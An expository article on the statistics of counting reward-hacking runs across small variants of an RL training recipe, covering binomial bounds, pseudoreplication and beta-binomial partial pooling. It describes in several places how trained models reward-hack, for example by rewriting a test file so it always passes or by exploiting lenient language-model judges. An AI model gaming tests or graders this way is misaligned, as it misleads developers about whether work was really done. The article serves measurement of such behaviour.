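# Partial pooling of rare-exploit counts across small variants of a training recipe

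## Counting exploits over repeated training runs

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating several related quantities together, with each estimate drawing partly on the data for the others. It is most useful when there are few observations of each quantity. Developers of AI models have this problem when they train a model several times under slightly different conditions and count how many of the resulting models have learned to cheat. Each training run is expensive and cheating may be rare, so the counts are zeros, ones and twos.

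### Exploits, recipes and seeds

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, only approximates what the developers want. An exploit is a way of earning reward without doing the intended task, usually called reward hacking in the literature. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple case. The model receives one file with a number puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution, and it may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can rewrite the test so that the test always passes. The paper defines reward hacking as earning the reward from the test when the answer to the original puzzle is wrong. Two of the eight off-the-shelf models trained in this environment learned to exploit it.

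A run is one complete training of a model. Its recipe is everything that defines it except the seed: the starting model, the data, the environment (the tasks and the program that scores them), the reward, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, especially which answers the model produces. Researchers partly decide what counts as recipe and what the seed controls. In *SimHack*, a study of when exploiting takes over a run, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) treat the order of the training problems as part of the recipe, so two random orders make two recipes. A team that lets the seed shuffle the problems estimates a slightly different quantity, an average over orders.

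The seed matters because training can strengthen only what the model has already produced. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace, but training could reinforce such an answer only if the model produced it and the judge accepted it. At the start, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 kinds of cheating answer under study. As a hypothetical example, if a model produces an exploit once in 10,000 answers and training samples 256 answers per step, the chance that the exploit appears in the first ten steps is 1 − 0.9999^2560, or about 23%.

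Training then magnifies early luck. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores every answer against the rest of its group. When an exploit is the only rewarded answer in a group of eight, it scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. When seven of the eight are rewarded, each scores only about 0.35 standard deviations above it. An exploit found by chance on a hard problem therefore changes the model much more than one found on an easy problem, and in their main runs exploits took hold only on hard problems.

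Runs of the same recipe can end very differently. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, ran one recipe with ten seeds. At step 120, seven runs were exploiting, two had collapsed into solving nothing, and one counted as honest although it passed the visible test on only 8% of the problems. Outcomes vary less with some recipes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), all five seeds of a recipe moved towards exploiting, but the starting model was already far along in that direction, since the automatic checker accepted 69.5% of its answers and only 30.5% were correct. Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in the starting model and saw exploits in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. Those runs are not pure repeats, because they used several judges and the seed also set how often the researchers had planted each kind of cheating answer.

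Researchers knew that results were sensitive to the seed before anyone trained language models this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues varied only the seed in several standard algorithms and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. Two runs with the same seed can also differ, because common training software is not fully deterministic, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). This is harmless for counting, because the count is meant to measure run-to-run chance and nondeterminism is one more source of it.

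### Why each variant gets only a few runs

A variant is a recipe that differs from another in one or a few respects, such as learning rate, model size or environment version. Teams accumulate variants as they test what changes do, and each variant needs its own runs. Deng and colleagues report an average of about 49 GPU-hours per run for a model of four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so ten seeds of one recipe take nearly 500 GPU-hours. To study exploits, they collected 325 runs over 33 recipes, or about ten runs per recipe.

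Most studies use fewer runs. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models at three strengths of a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and in another experiment four models with two seeds each. With so few runs, chance variation can be larger than the effect of the change. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a score for how far behaviour depended on a given factor. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one run per objective, either could have scored higher.

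### One run is one observation

Sampling thousands of outputs from a finished model takes a fraction of the compute needed to train it. Those outputs show how often that particular model exploits, but they give almost no information about whether training with another seed would produce a model that exploits at all. Treating them as independent samples of the training recipe is pseudoreplication, which Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes as counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent. The example there is a network simulation with a million packets, all from one run with one seed, which amounts to one experimental unit observed a million times.

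Treating outputs from the same training run as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in exploit rates. Suppose a team trains ten models under one recipe and samples 1,000 outputs from each. One model exploits in 960 of its outputs and the other nine never do. The team has 960 exploits in 10,000 outputs, and the textbook formula for independent observations gives a 95% interval from 9.0% to 10.2%. Counting runs instead gives 1 of 10, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 44.5%. The wider interval is the right one for judging what an eleventh run will do. Some safety researchers apply the same principle at the level of prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) never treats single generations as independent draws, and reports that doing so would cause more than hundredfold inflation for one of its measurements.

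The unit of counting is always the training run. A variant's exploit count x is the number of its n runs in which the exploit emerged by a fixed training step. The share of a run's outputs that show the exploit is used only to decide whether that run counts. A table that lists 960 of 1,000 outputs for one variant and 1 of 10 runs for another compares two different quantities.

The count also depends on the training step at which counting stops and on the definition of "exploited". Deng and colleagues look for the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward. Lyu and colleagues require a rise of only five percentage points over the starting rate, at two evaluations in a row within 300 steps. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's report on small-scale experiments, describes a planted exploit that rewarded the model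 for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% at step 100, when the rate was still rising. Under a threshold of one half at step 100, that run counts as not exploited.

Two other kinds of run need a rule in advance. One run of Golechha and colleagues learned to exploit and later stopped, so it counts if the exploit only has to emerge by the final step, but not if the exploit has to be present at that step. A run that collapses scores zero only because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* points out. Collapsed runs are therefore best reported separately. From here on, the final step and the definition are taken as given and the same for every variant.

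### The binomial model and the meaning of zero

Let p be the per-run exploit probability, the chance that a fresh run of a given variant ends up exploiting. If the n runs of the variant are independent and share the same p, the count x follows a binomial distribution:

P(x exploits in n runs) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs exploit. With x fixed and p varying, the same formula is the likelihood, which measures how well each value of p accounts for the count. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and whether they are depends on what the recipe includes. For example, the 33 main runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted exploits start from only three fine-tuned models. Runs that share a starting model are independent repeats of a recipe that starts from that exact model, but not of one that includes the fine-tuning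 that produced it.

An invented example will serve from here to the end. A team has five variants, A to E, and trains each one ten times.

| Variant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

E looks worse than A in the table, and may be, but every count could have come from the same p. A variant with a true p of 10% yields no exploits in ten runs 35% of the time, one 39% of the time and two 19% of the time.

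Zero counts are the easiest to misread. The chance of seeing no exploit in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any larger p would produce a zero count less than 5% of the time. Variant A had no exploits in 10 runs, so its upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten runs without an exploit are therefore compatible with a recipe that produces an exploiting model one time in four. A recipe with p = 5% would produce no exploits in ten runs 60% of the time, and one with p = 20% would do so 11% of the time.

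When no run shows an exploit, the upper bound on the exploit rate falls roughly as 3/n, so after 50 runs it is still about 5.8%. Getting it under 1% takes 299 exploit-free runs. At 49 GPU-hours each, that is about 14,700 GPU-hours, more than Deng and colleagues spent on their entire collection. Few teams will spend that much compute on one variant. A team can reach a count like 50 with less compute by adding up runs it already has, but those runs belong to different variants.

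### Pooling and exchangeability

There are three broad ways to estimate the exploit probability of each of the five variants. No pooling uses only the variant's own ten runs. Complete pooling treats all fifty runs as runs of one variant, which here gives 3 exploits in 50. Partial pooling gives some weight to the variant's own runs and some to the others, commonly through a beta-binomial model, which treats the variants' probabilities as draws from one distribution.

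Partial pooling in its plain form relies on the judgement that the variants are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, we have no reason to expect a higher probability in one variant than in another. For example, five unopened boxes of eggs in a shop are exchangeable to a customer who has no reason to expect more broken eggs in one than in another. One box may have been knocked in the van, but the customer can't tell which. If the customer sees an assistant drop the fourth box, the boxes are no longer exchangeable, even though nobody has opened them.

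Training variants work the same way. Two recipes that differ by a small change in learning rate may be exchangeable to a team that doesn't know whether the change raises or lowers the exploit rate. A recipe that samples four times as many answers per problem is more like the dropped box, since more samples give a rare exploit more chances to appear.

Exchangeability alone does not determine how much weight the other variants should get. If the five probabilities in the invented table are nearly equal, the forty runs of A to D are almost as informative about E as forty more runs of E would be, and E's two exploits are probably partly bad luck. If a modest change of recipe can move the probability from near zero to near one, those forty runs provide almost no evidence about E. When are runs of one variant evidence about another, and how many runs of the second variant are they equivalent to?

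## Reporting each variant alone, or all runs as one count

In the estimate for one variant, the other variants' runs get zero weight under no pooling and full weight under complete pooling. Both methods are common when people count events in small groups. For example, basket trials test one cancer drug on several types of tumour that share a molecular alteration. In *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name separate analysis of each tumour type and pooled analysis of all patients as the two most common approaches.

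### Separate counts

Under no pooling, the team reports each row of its table with its own interval. Variant E had 2 exploits in 10 runs, and the exact 95% interval for its p goes from 2.5% to 55.6%. The interval is wide, but it assumes only that E's ten runs are independent and share the same p. The team doesn't have to judge whether E resembles A. If it later finds a bug in variant C's environment, it can drop that row and the other four remain correct. Anyone can check a row with the binomial formula.

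Separate counts also let readers add up the five rows or fit a model to them, but they cannot recover the rows from "3 of 50" alone. This is a good reason to print the separate counts even when the main result is some other estimate.

A low bound on a single variant's exploit rate requires many runs. Under the 3/n rule, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, n runs without an exploit give an upper bound of about 3/n. The 299 exploit-free runs needed for a bound of 1% would take about 14,700 GPU-hours for one variant of the four-billion-parameter model that Deng and colleagues trained, and about 73,000 for all five variants. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 13 GPU-hours per run, so 299 runs of it would take about 4,000.

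That budget is enough only if no run produces an exploit, and a variant with a true p of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 runs without one only 22% of the time. If one exploit turns up, the team needs 473 runs in total to put the bound below 1%. Each 95% bound can also be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that all five hold may be as low as 77%. For 95% confidence in all five together, the bound for variant A rises from 26% to 37%.

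A bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information instead. Suppose the team knows from hundreds of runs that an older recipe exploits 20% of the time. If it compares that 20% with the 26% bound for A, it will keep the older recipe. But A is probably the better choice, because a variant with p = 20% would produce ten clean runs out of ten, as A did, only 11% of the time.

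There is evidence that runs of other recipes can be informative. Deng and colleagues tried to predict the median training step at which exploiting takes over, for eight recipes of their larger model. Predictions from five real runs of a recipe had an average error of 23.5%, measured against five further runs of that recipe. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had an error of 11.3%. The simulator also used answers sampled from the larger model before training and a built-in description of how the recipes differed, so this is not a test of simply adding up counts.

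### One combined count

Complete pooling gives 3 exploits in 50 runs, or 6%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.3% to 16.5%. If all five variants had the same exploit rate, the team could also bound that rate at 1% with 60 exploit-free runs of each variant, instead of 299 of each.

A combined estimate doesn't require the variants to share one p, although the lack of a shared p is the usual objection to it. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) make this argument in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis* for meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies. They separate the assumption that every study has the same true effect from the weaker assumption that each study has its own fixed effect, which may or may not match the others. Under the weaker assumption, the combined estimate is still valid as an estimate of the average effect over the populations studied.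 For training runs, 6% estimates the average p of the five variants, weighted by number of runs.

In a talk of the same title, Rice, Lumley and Higgins (2025) apply the argument to counts. Their example is pain after kidney biopsies in 18 studies, whose rates ranged from 0.3% to 21%. Five standard ways of averaging the proportions gave answers from 0.8% to 9.6%. Dividing the total number of patients with pain by the total number of patients gave 4.3%, with an interval from 3.8% to 5.0%. This method needs no transformation or correction for zeros. By a 1956 result of Hoeffding's, the exact binomial interval remains valid when the rates differ, and is if anything slightly too wide. Suppose each of five variants has ten runs, four never exploit, and the fifth has p = 30%, for an average of 6%. All the chance variation comes from the fifth variant, so the combined rate has a standard error of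 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 from the binomial formula for 50 runs at 6%.

*The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches to meta-analysis* (2026) disputes this defence, arguing that the method needs an additional and unrealistic assumption about the data in systematic reviews, and that its intervals don't account for its post hoc nature. The criticism is probably weaker for a team that fixes its variants and run numbers before training, because it has chosen in advance which average to estimate. It applies more strongly to a team that adds runs to whichever variant looks interesting.

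The combined count is useful when the average matters. For example, a team deciding whether to fix a flaw in an environment that all its recipes use may want to know how often the flaw leads to an exploit across those recipes. The average is much less useful for choosing which variant to train next. It also depends on which variants are in the table. Without E, the combined count falls from 3 of 50 (6%) to 1 of 40 (2.5%), though A to D have not changed.

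Jiang and colleagues found seven exploiting runs out of ten with the recipe, and two out of ten when they changed one setting, λ, from 0 to 10. The combined count is 9 of 20, or 45%, which describes neither setting well. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that a combined estimate may be an effect that does not exist in any population.

In medicine this can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues cite a basket trial of the drug vemurafenib, in which 42% of patients with one form of lung cancer responded and almost none with colorectal cancer did. A pooled response rate would make the drug look promising for colorectal patients. The review *Basket trials in oncology* notes that pooling tumour types this way can increase the false positive rate. With exploit counts, a few clean variants can instead make a bad one look safe.

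### How differences between variants reduce the value of runs

The standard error of 3.4 points for the combined rate comes from the binomial formula, √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50). It is adequate for the average of these five variants. But the team often wants the rate for a wider family of recipes, including small changes it has not tried. The five variants are a sample from that family, and another five might have had a different average. Adding runs to the same five does not remove this uncertainty.

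The spread between variants, rho, measures how much their true probabilities differ. It is 0 when all variants have the same p, and 1 when every variant either always exploits or never does. With n runs per variant, the variance of the combined rate is the binomial variance multiplied by

1 + (n − 1) · rho

*Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives the same factor for a single count. The factor is 1 when rho is 0 and n when rho is 1, in which case ten runs of one variant give no more information than one run. Dividing the total number of runs by the factor gives the effective number of runs, which is how many independent runs would give the same precision.

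For the five variants, a simple estimate of rho is 0.0465 (the next section covers estimation). The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.0465, or about 1.42. The 50 runs therefore give about as much information as 35 independent runs, and the standard error rises from 3.4 to 4.0 points.

That is a modest loss, but it grows with the number of runs per variant. If the team trained each of the five variants 100 times, the factor would be 5.6 and the 500 runs would be equivalent to only 89 independent runs. With the same rho, more runs of these five variants could never raise that number above 5/0.0465, or about 108. Adding variants is better than adding seeds for learning about a family of recipes. If the team spread the 500 runs evenly over 50 variants, they would be equivalent to about 350 independent runs.

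Young-Xu and Chan (2008), in *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, found a larger loss in medical data. They counted patients who stopped taking the antifungal drug terbinafine because of side effects, using 41 groups with about 3,000 patients in total. The standard error was 0.34 percentage points when they treated the patients as one group and 0.59 when they allowed for differences between groups, so the 3,000 patients gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The loss was large even though their estimate of rho was only 0.027, because the groups averaged 73 patients each. They also cite a simulation by Ennis and Bi in which ignoring such differences produced false positives 44% of the time instead of 5%.

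The effective number depends on the question as well as the data. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows that was equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The team's 50 runs count as at least 50 independent runs for estimating the average of the five variants tested, and about 35 for the average of the family they came from. For estimating E alone, they count as 10 if the other variants are unrelated to it, and up to 50 if all five are identical.

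### Testing whether variants are alike

A team may run a statistical test and pool the runs if it finds no difference between the variants. The usual choice is the chi-square test for equal probabilities. If all five variants had the same p, the best estimate of p would be 6%, and each variant would be expected to have 0.6 exploits in ten runs. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between each count and 0.6, divided by 10 × 0.06 × 0.94, the binomial variance of one count. The sum is 3.2, so the statistic is 3.2/0.564, or 5.67.

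With five variants there are four degrees of freedom, because any four of the differences determine the fifth. If the variants had equal probabilities, the statistic would average about 4 and exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time. It would reach 5.67 or more about 22% of the time, so the test does not reject equal probabilities.

Even the 22% is unreliable, because the approximation behind it needs larger counts. The exact probabilities show that if three exploits fall at random among the 50 runs, they land in three different variants 51% of the time, two in one variant and one in another 46% of the time, and all in one variant 3% of the time. The team saw two in one variant and one in another, and chance produces a pattern at least this uneven 49% of the time. With only three exploits, the test can reject only if all three are in the same variant.

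The test therefore misses large differences. Suppose four variants never exploit and the fifth has p = 20%. The test rejects only when the fifth variant exploits in at least three of its ten runs, which happens 32% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' two settings had seven exploiting runs and two. Under an exact two-sided test, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Leaving out the three collapsed runs lowers this to about 1.5%.

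Domínguez Islas and Rice (2018), in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis*, also note that the test has low power when there are few studies. Some analysts compensate by using a threshold of 10% instead of 5%, which would not have changed the result for the five variants. Cochrane tells reviewers not to take a non-significant result as evidence that studies are alike, and never to use the test to choose a method of combining them. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* recommends basing the choice mainly on whether the studies are similar in ways that could change the effect.

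Data that pass the test can still suggest enough spread between variants to reduce the effective number of runs by 30%. Here, dividing the test statistic of 5.67 by its four degrees of freedom gives 1.42, the same factor that reduced the 50 runs to 35.

Pooling after a passed test does the most harm when one variant is much worse than the rest. If four variants never exploit and the fifth has a true exploit rate of 20%, the test fails to reject 68% of the time, and in those cases the fifth variant always has at most two exploits. A team that then pooled its runs would report a rate of at most 4% (2 of 50) for the fifth variant.

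## Partial pooling with a beta-binomial model

Three exploits in 50 runs are too few for a test to determine whether the team should report the five variants separately or together. Partial pooling avoids that choice by estimating how much the variants differ and using that estimate to set how far each variant's rate moves towards the average, an adjustment known as shrinkage. Every variant ends up at the average if the counts differ no more than expected by chance, and keeps roughly its own rate if they differ far more.

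### The two levels of the model

The usual model for counts has two levels. At the upper level, each variant has its own per-run exploit probability p_i, and these probabilities are independent draws from one beta distribution. At the lower level, the count x_i is binomial, with n_i runs and probability p_i:

p_i ~ Beta(α, β)

x_i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". A beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1). The parameters α and β are easier to read after a change of form:

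- μ = α/(α + β) is the average probability.
- M = α + β is the prior strength. With a large M the variants' probabilities lie close to μ, and with a small M they scatter widely.
- ρ = 1/(M + 1) is the spread between variants.

The variance of the p_i is μ(1 − μ)/(M + 1), or ρ · μ(1 − μ). Probabilities with mean μ can have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so ρ is the actual variance as a share of that maximum.

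ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same variant. The chance that both exploit is the average of p², which equals μ² + ρ · μ(1 − μ), whereas two unrelated runs would both exploit with probability μ². With μ = 6% and ρ = 0.0465, the values for the five variants, one exploiting run raises the chance that the next run of the same variant exploits from 6% to 10.4%.

To get the probability of a count without knowing p, we average the binomial formula over the beta distribution. The product of the two is again a power of p times a power of 1 − p, so the integral has a closed form:

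P(x exploits in n runs) = C(n, x) · B(x + α, n − x + β) / B(α, β)

Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) from 0 to 1. This is the beta-binomial distribution, and it gives more zeros and more high counts than a binomial with the same average. For ten runs at an average of 6%:

| Exploits in 10 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every variant has p = 6% | 54% | 34% | 10% | 1.9% |
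| Beta-binomial, μ = 6%, M = 20.5 | 60% | 26% | 10% | 4.4% |

### The estimate for one variant

Suppose for now that α and β are known. A variant has x exploits in n runs, and the team wants its p. Bayes' rule multiplies the beta density by the likelihood, p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x), and the result is another beta distribution, Beta(α + x, β + n − x). Its mean is the partially pooled estimate:

(Mμ + x)/(M + n)

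The formula is the exploit rate the variant would have if the team had already seen Mμ exploits in M earlier runs. It is also a weighted average of two rates:

M/(M + n) · μ + n/(M + n) · x/n

The estimate gives weight n/(M + n) to the variant's own rate, x/n, and the rest to the average probability. The weights are equal when n = M. Complete pooling corresponds to an infinite M, and the estimate approaches x/n as M approaches zero. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting such models, counts the prior as M − 2 observations instead of M because it uses the peak of the prior distribution rather than its mean. The model is the same under both conventions.

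### Estimating the spread from the counts

The team does not know μ and M, so it estimates them from the table. For μ it can use the combined rate of 6%. For M it can use the chi-square statistic, which came to 5.67 for the five variants. The statistic averages about k − 1 when k variants share one p, and differences between them multiply this average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the factor that reduced the 50 runs to 35. Setting the statistic divided by k − 1 equal to that factor and solving for ρ gives the moment estimate:

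ρ = (chi-square/(k − 1) − 1)/(n − 1) = (5.674/4 − 1)/9 = 0.0465

So M = 1/0.0465 − 1, or about 20.5, with α = 1.23 and β = 19.28. The evidence from the other variants is worth about 20 runs when the team estimates any one of them, twice as much as that variant's own ten. Each variant's own rate gets a weight of 33%:

| Variant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits in 10 runs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
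| No pooling | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Partial pooling | 4.0% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Complete pooling | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The estimates for A, B and D are no longer zero, a value that was implausible after only ten runs. E is still the worst variant, but its estimate is about half its observed rate. If E had shown 20 exploits in 100 runs, with μ and M unchanged, its estimate would be 17.6%, because its own data would carry 83% of the weight.

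Pooling also narrows the intervals. The 95% upper bound for A falls from 26% to 11%, and the 95% interval for E narrows from 2.5–55.6% to 2.5–23.5%. Most of this added precision comes from assuming that the five variants belong in one group, and from a value of M that five small counts determine only roughly.

The model also predicts p for a recipe that the team has not trained, with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. The distribution is lopsided, with about an 11% chance that the new variant's p is below 1% and a 2% chance that it is above 20%. Separate counts cannot produce a forecast for a new recipe, and complete pooling produces 6% with no allowance for differences between recipes.

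The moment estimate of ρ is negative whenever the statistic is below k − 1. Analysts then set ρ to zero, and partial pooling becomes complete pooling. A common alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable under the beta-binomial formula. It works when variants have different numbers of runs. For the five variants it gives an M of about 40, double the moment estimate, which lowers E's estimate to 8.7%.

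### Plugging in estimates or averaging over them

The calculation so far is an example of empirical Bayes, which estimates α and β from the data and then treats them as known. It is quick and easy to check with a calculator, but its intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about μ and M. For the five variants, the average has a standard error of about 4 points, and two reasonable methods gave M values of 20 and 40.

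Full Bayes gives μ and M a prior distribution of their own, often called a hyperprior, and averages the estimates over all the values that remain plausible after seeing the counts. A small version of the calculation shows the effect. Suppose the team keeps μ at 6% and considers three values of M equally likely beforehand:

| Prior strength M | 5 | 20.5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the five observed counts | 0.37% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
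| Weight after seeing the counts | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| Estimate for E | 15.3% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

The weighted average for E is 10.6%, the same as the plug-in estimate. But the standard deviation rises from 5.5 to 6.6 points, because it now includes how E's estimate varies with M. Letting μ vary would increase it further.

A full analysis does the same over a continuous range, usually by simulation. The analyst has to choose the hyperprior. The Stan tutorial makes all values of μ equally likely and gives M a density proportional to M^(−2.5) for M above 1. A common alternative is flat in μ and in 1/√M, which is roughly the square root of ρ. Its density in M falls more slowly as M grows, so it favours somewhat more pooling. The choice hardly matters when there are many groups.

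### The rat tumours

The standard example of this model comes from toxicology. Laboratories that test chemicals on rats keep an untreated control group, and some control rats develop tumours anyway. In 1982 R. E. Tarone found that for many kinds of tumour, the rate in control groups varied more between experiments than a binomial model allows, and fitted a beta-binomial model to the past control groups. Gelman and colleagues later used 71 of the groups in their textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, 70 from past experiments and one from the current experiment, in which 4 of 14 rats (28.6%) had tumours. How much should the 70 past groups affect the estimate for the current group?

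A worked example from Carnegie Mellon University starts with a crude version of empirical Bayes. The 70 past rates have a mean of 13.6% and a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has α = 1.356 and β = 8.615, so M is about 10. The estimate for the current group is (1.356 + 4)/(9.97 + 14), or about 22%.

This M is too small because the calculation treats the observed rates as the true probabilities. Most groups had about 20 rats, and at a tumour probability of 13.6%, chance alone would give the rates of such groups a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, so much of the scatter between groups is noise. Full Bayes and the chi-square method used for the five variants both allow for this noise. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Hierarchical Model*, Li (2020) gave α and β wide priors and obtained averages of 3.4 and 20.5 from all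 71 groups, so M is about 24. This lowers the estimate for the current group to about 20%.

The 71 groups were enough for Li to rule out a single common probability, but they left a good deal of uncertainty about the spread, with 95% intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 for α and 9.7 to 41 for β. Toxicologists also saw the problem with plugging in estimates from past groups, and Sun (2001), in *On the use of historical control data for trend test in carcinogenicity*, extended Tarone's method to include the error in those estimates.

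### Why the variants count as draws from one distribution

The team chose the five recipes, perhaps for reasons unrelated to exploits, rather than drawing them from a beta distribution. The argument for treating their exploit probabilities as random draws starts from the judgement that the variants are exchangeable.

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of an unlimited sequence of yes-or-no events carries no information, their joint probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a probability p from some distribution and then produced the events independently with that p. The same reasoning applies one level up, to the variants. If they are exchangeable, and the team can imagine an unlimited supply of similar ones, their probabilities behave like independent draws from a common distribution that the team doesn't know.

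Analysts choose a beta for that distribution because it makes the formulas simple and can take many shapes, but the theorem does not require it. Five counts provide almost no check on this choice. If some recipes in a family almost never led to exploits and the others usually did, a beta distribution with a single peak would describe the family badly.

Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, built a general method on exchangeability. For measurements with normal errors, their method estimates each quantity as an average of its own measurement and the overall mean, each weighted by its precision (one divided by a variance). The beta-binomial weights follow the same rule. The sampling variance of a variant's observed rate averages μ(1 − μ) · M/(M + 1)/n, and the variance between variants is μ(1 − μ)/(M + 1). The two precisions are therefore in the ratio n to M,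 as are the weights in the formula for one variant.

### Does shrinkage reduce the error?

A second argument for shrinkage does not assume that the true rates are random draws. James and Stein showed in 1961 that when three or more normal means are estimated at once, pulling the observed values towards a common point gives a smaller expected total squared error than using them unchanged, whatever the true means are. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applies this to three practical problems: predicting baseball averages, estimating rates of the disease toxoplasmosis and checking the behaviour of a statistical test. In each, the mean squared error was less than half that of the unpooled estimates.

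Their baseball data contain the hits of 18 players in their first 45 attempts of the 1970 season. The Stan tutorial fits its models to the same data and lists each player's record for the rest of the season, so the methods can be compared. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 6.9 percentage points without pooling, about 4.2 with the beta-binomial model, and about 4.0 with complete pooling.

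Partial pooling was therefore much better than no pooling, but no better than one shared average. Over 45 attempts, these players' true abilities differed too little for their individual records to add much. Partial pooling was clearly better than the shared average for the most extreme player, Roberto Clemente. He had hits in 40% of his first 45 attempts, and the model estimated 32%. He had hits in 35% of his attempts over the rest of the season, while the shared average was below 27%. Shrinkage can also make a single estimate worse. Ellie Rodriguez started at 22.2% and the model moved this up to 25%, but he finished the season at 22.6%. James and Stein's guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a variant unlike the others can get worse even when the total error falls.

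Suppose the true probabilities come from the fitted beta distribution, with μ = 6% and M = 20.5, and the team knows both values. The typical error is then 7.3 percentage points for a variant's own rate from ten runs, 5.1 points for using 6% for every variant, and 4.2 points for the partially pooled estimate. In practice the team has to estimate μ and M from the same 50 runs, which removes some of partial pooling's advantage.

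### The log-odds alternative

Many analysts replace the beta distribution with a normal distribution of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

log(p_i/(1 − p_i)) ~ Normal(m, s)

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the log odds across variants. The count is still binomial. In this logit-normal model, the estimate has no simple formula and has to be computed numerically.

Its main advantage is that other terms, such as the learning rate or model size, are easy to add to the right-hand side. It also measures differences on a scale that suits rare events. In log odds, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points, by contrast, means something quite different around an average of 6% than around 50%.

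The choice between a beta and a logit-normal distribution can change the estimates. For the baseball players, the Stan tutorial's estimates ran from 22% to 32% with the beta model and only from 24% to 29% with the log-odds model. Part of that difference probably comes from the hyperpriors rather than the shapes of the distributions. But the shapes also differ near zero, where a beta density with α below 1 is highest and a logit-normal density always falls to zero. That beta shape fits a family in which most variants practically never exploit.

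### Use in AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI systems have begun to use partial pooling, mostly in its log-odds form. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The package is meant for evaluations in which questions are grouped into subjects and subjects into broader domains, and some tests are so expensive that they have fewer than 20 results each. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and pooling hardly changed them because there were so many questions.

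Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used the same family of models, called generalized linear mixed models, to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST. They separate a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. The same distinction applies to a team's five variants, whose average can differ from the average of the family they came from. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy on the wider set of questions, but required more assumptions.

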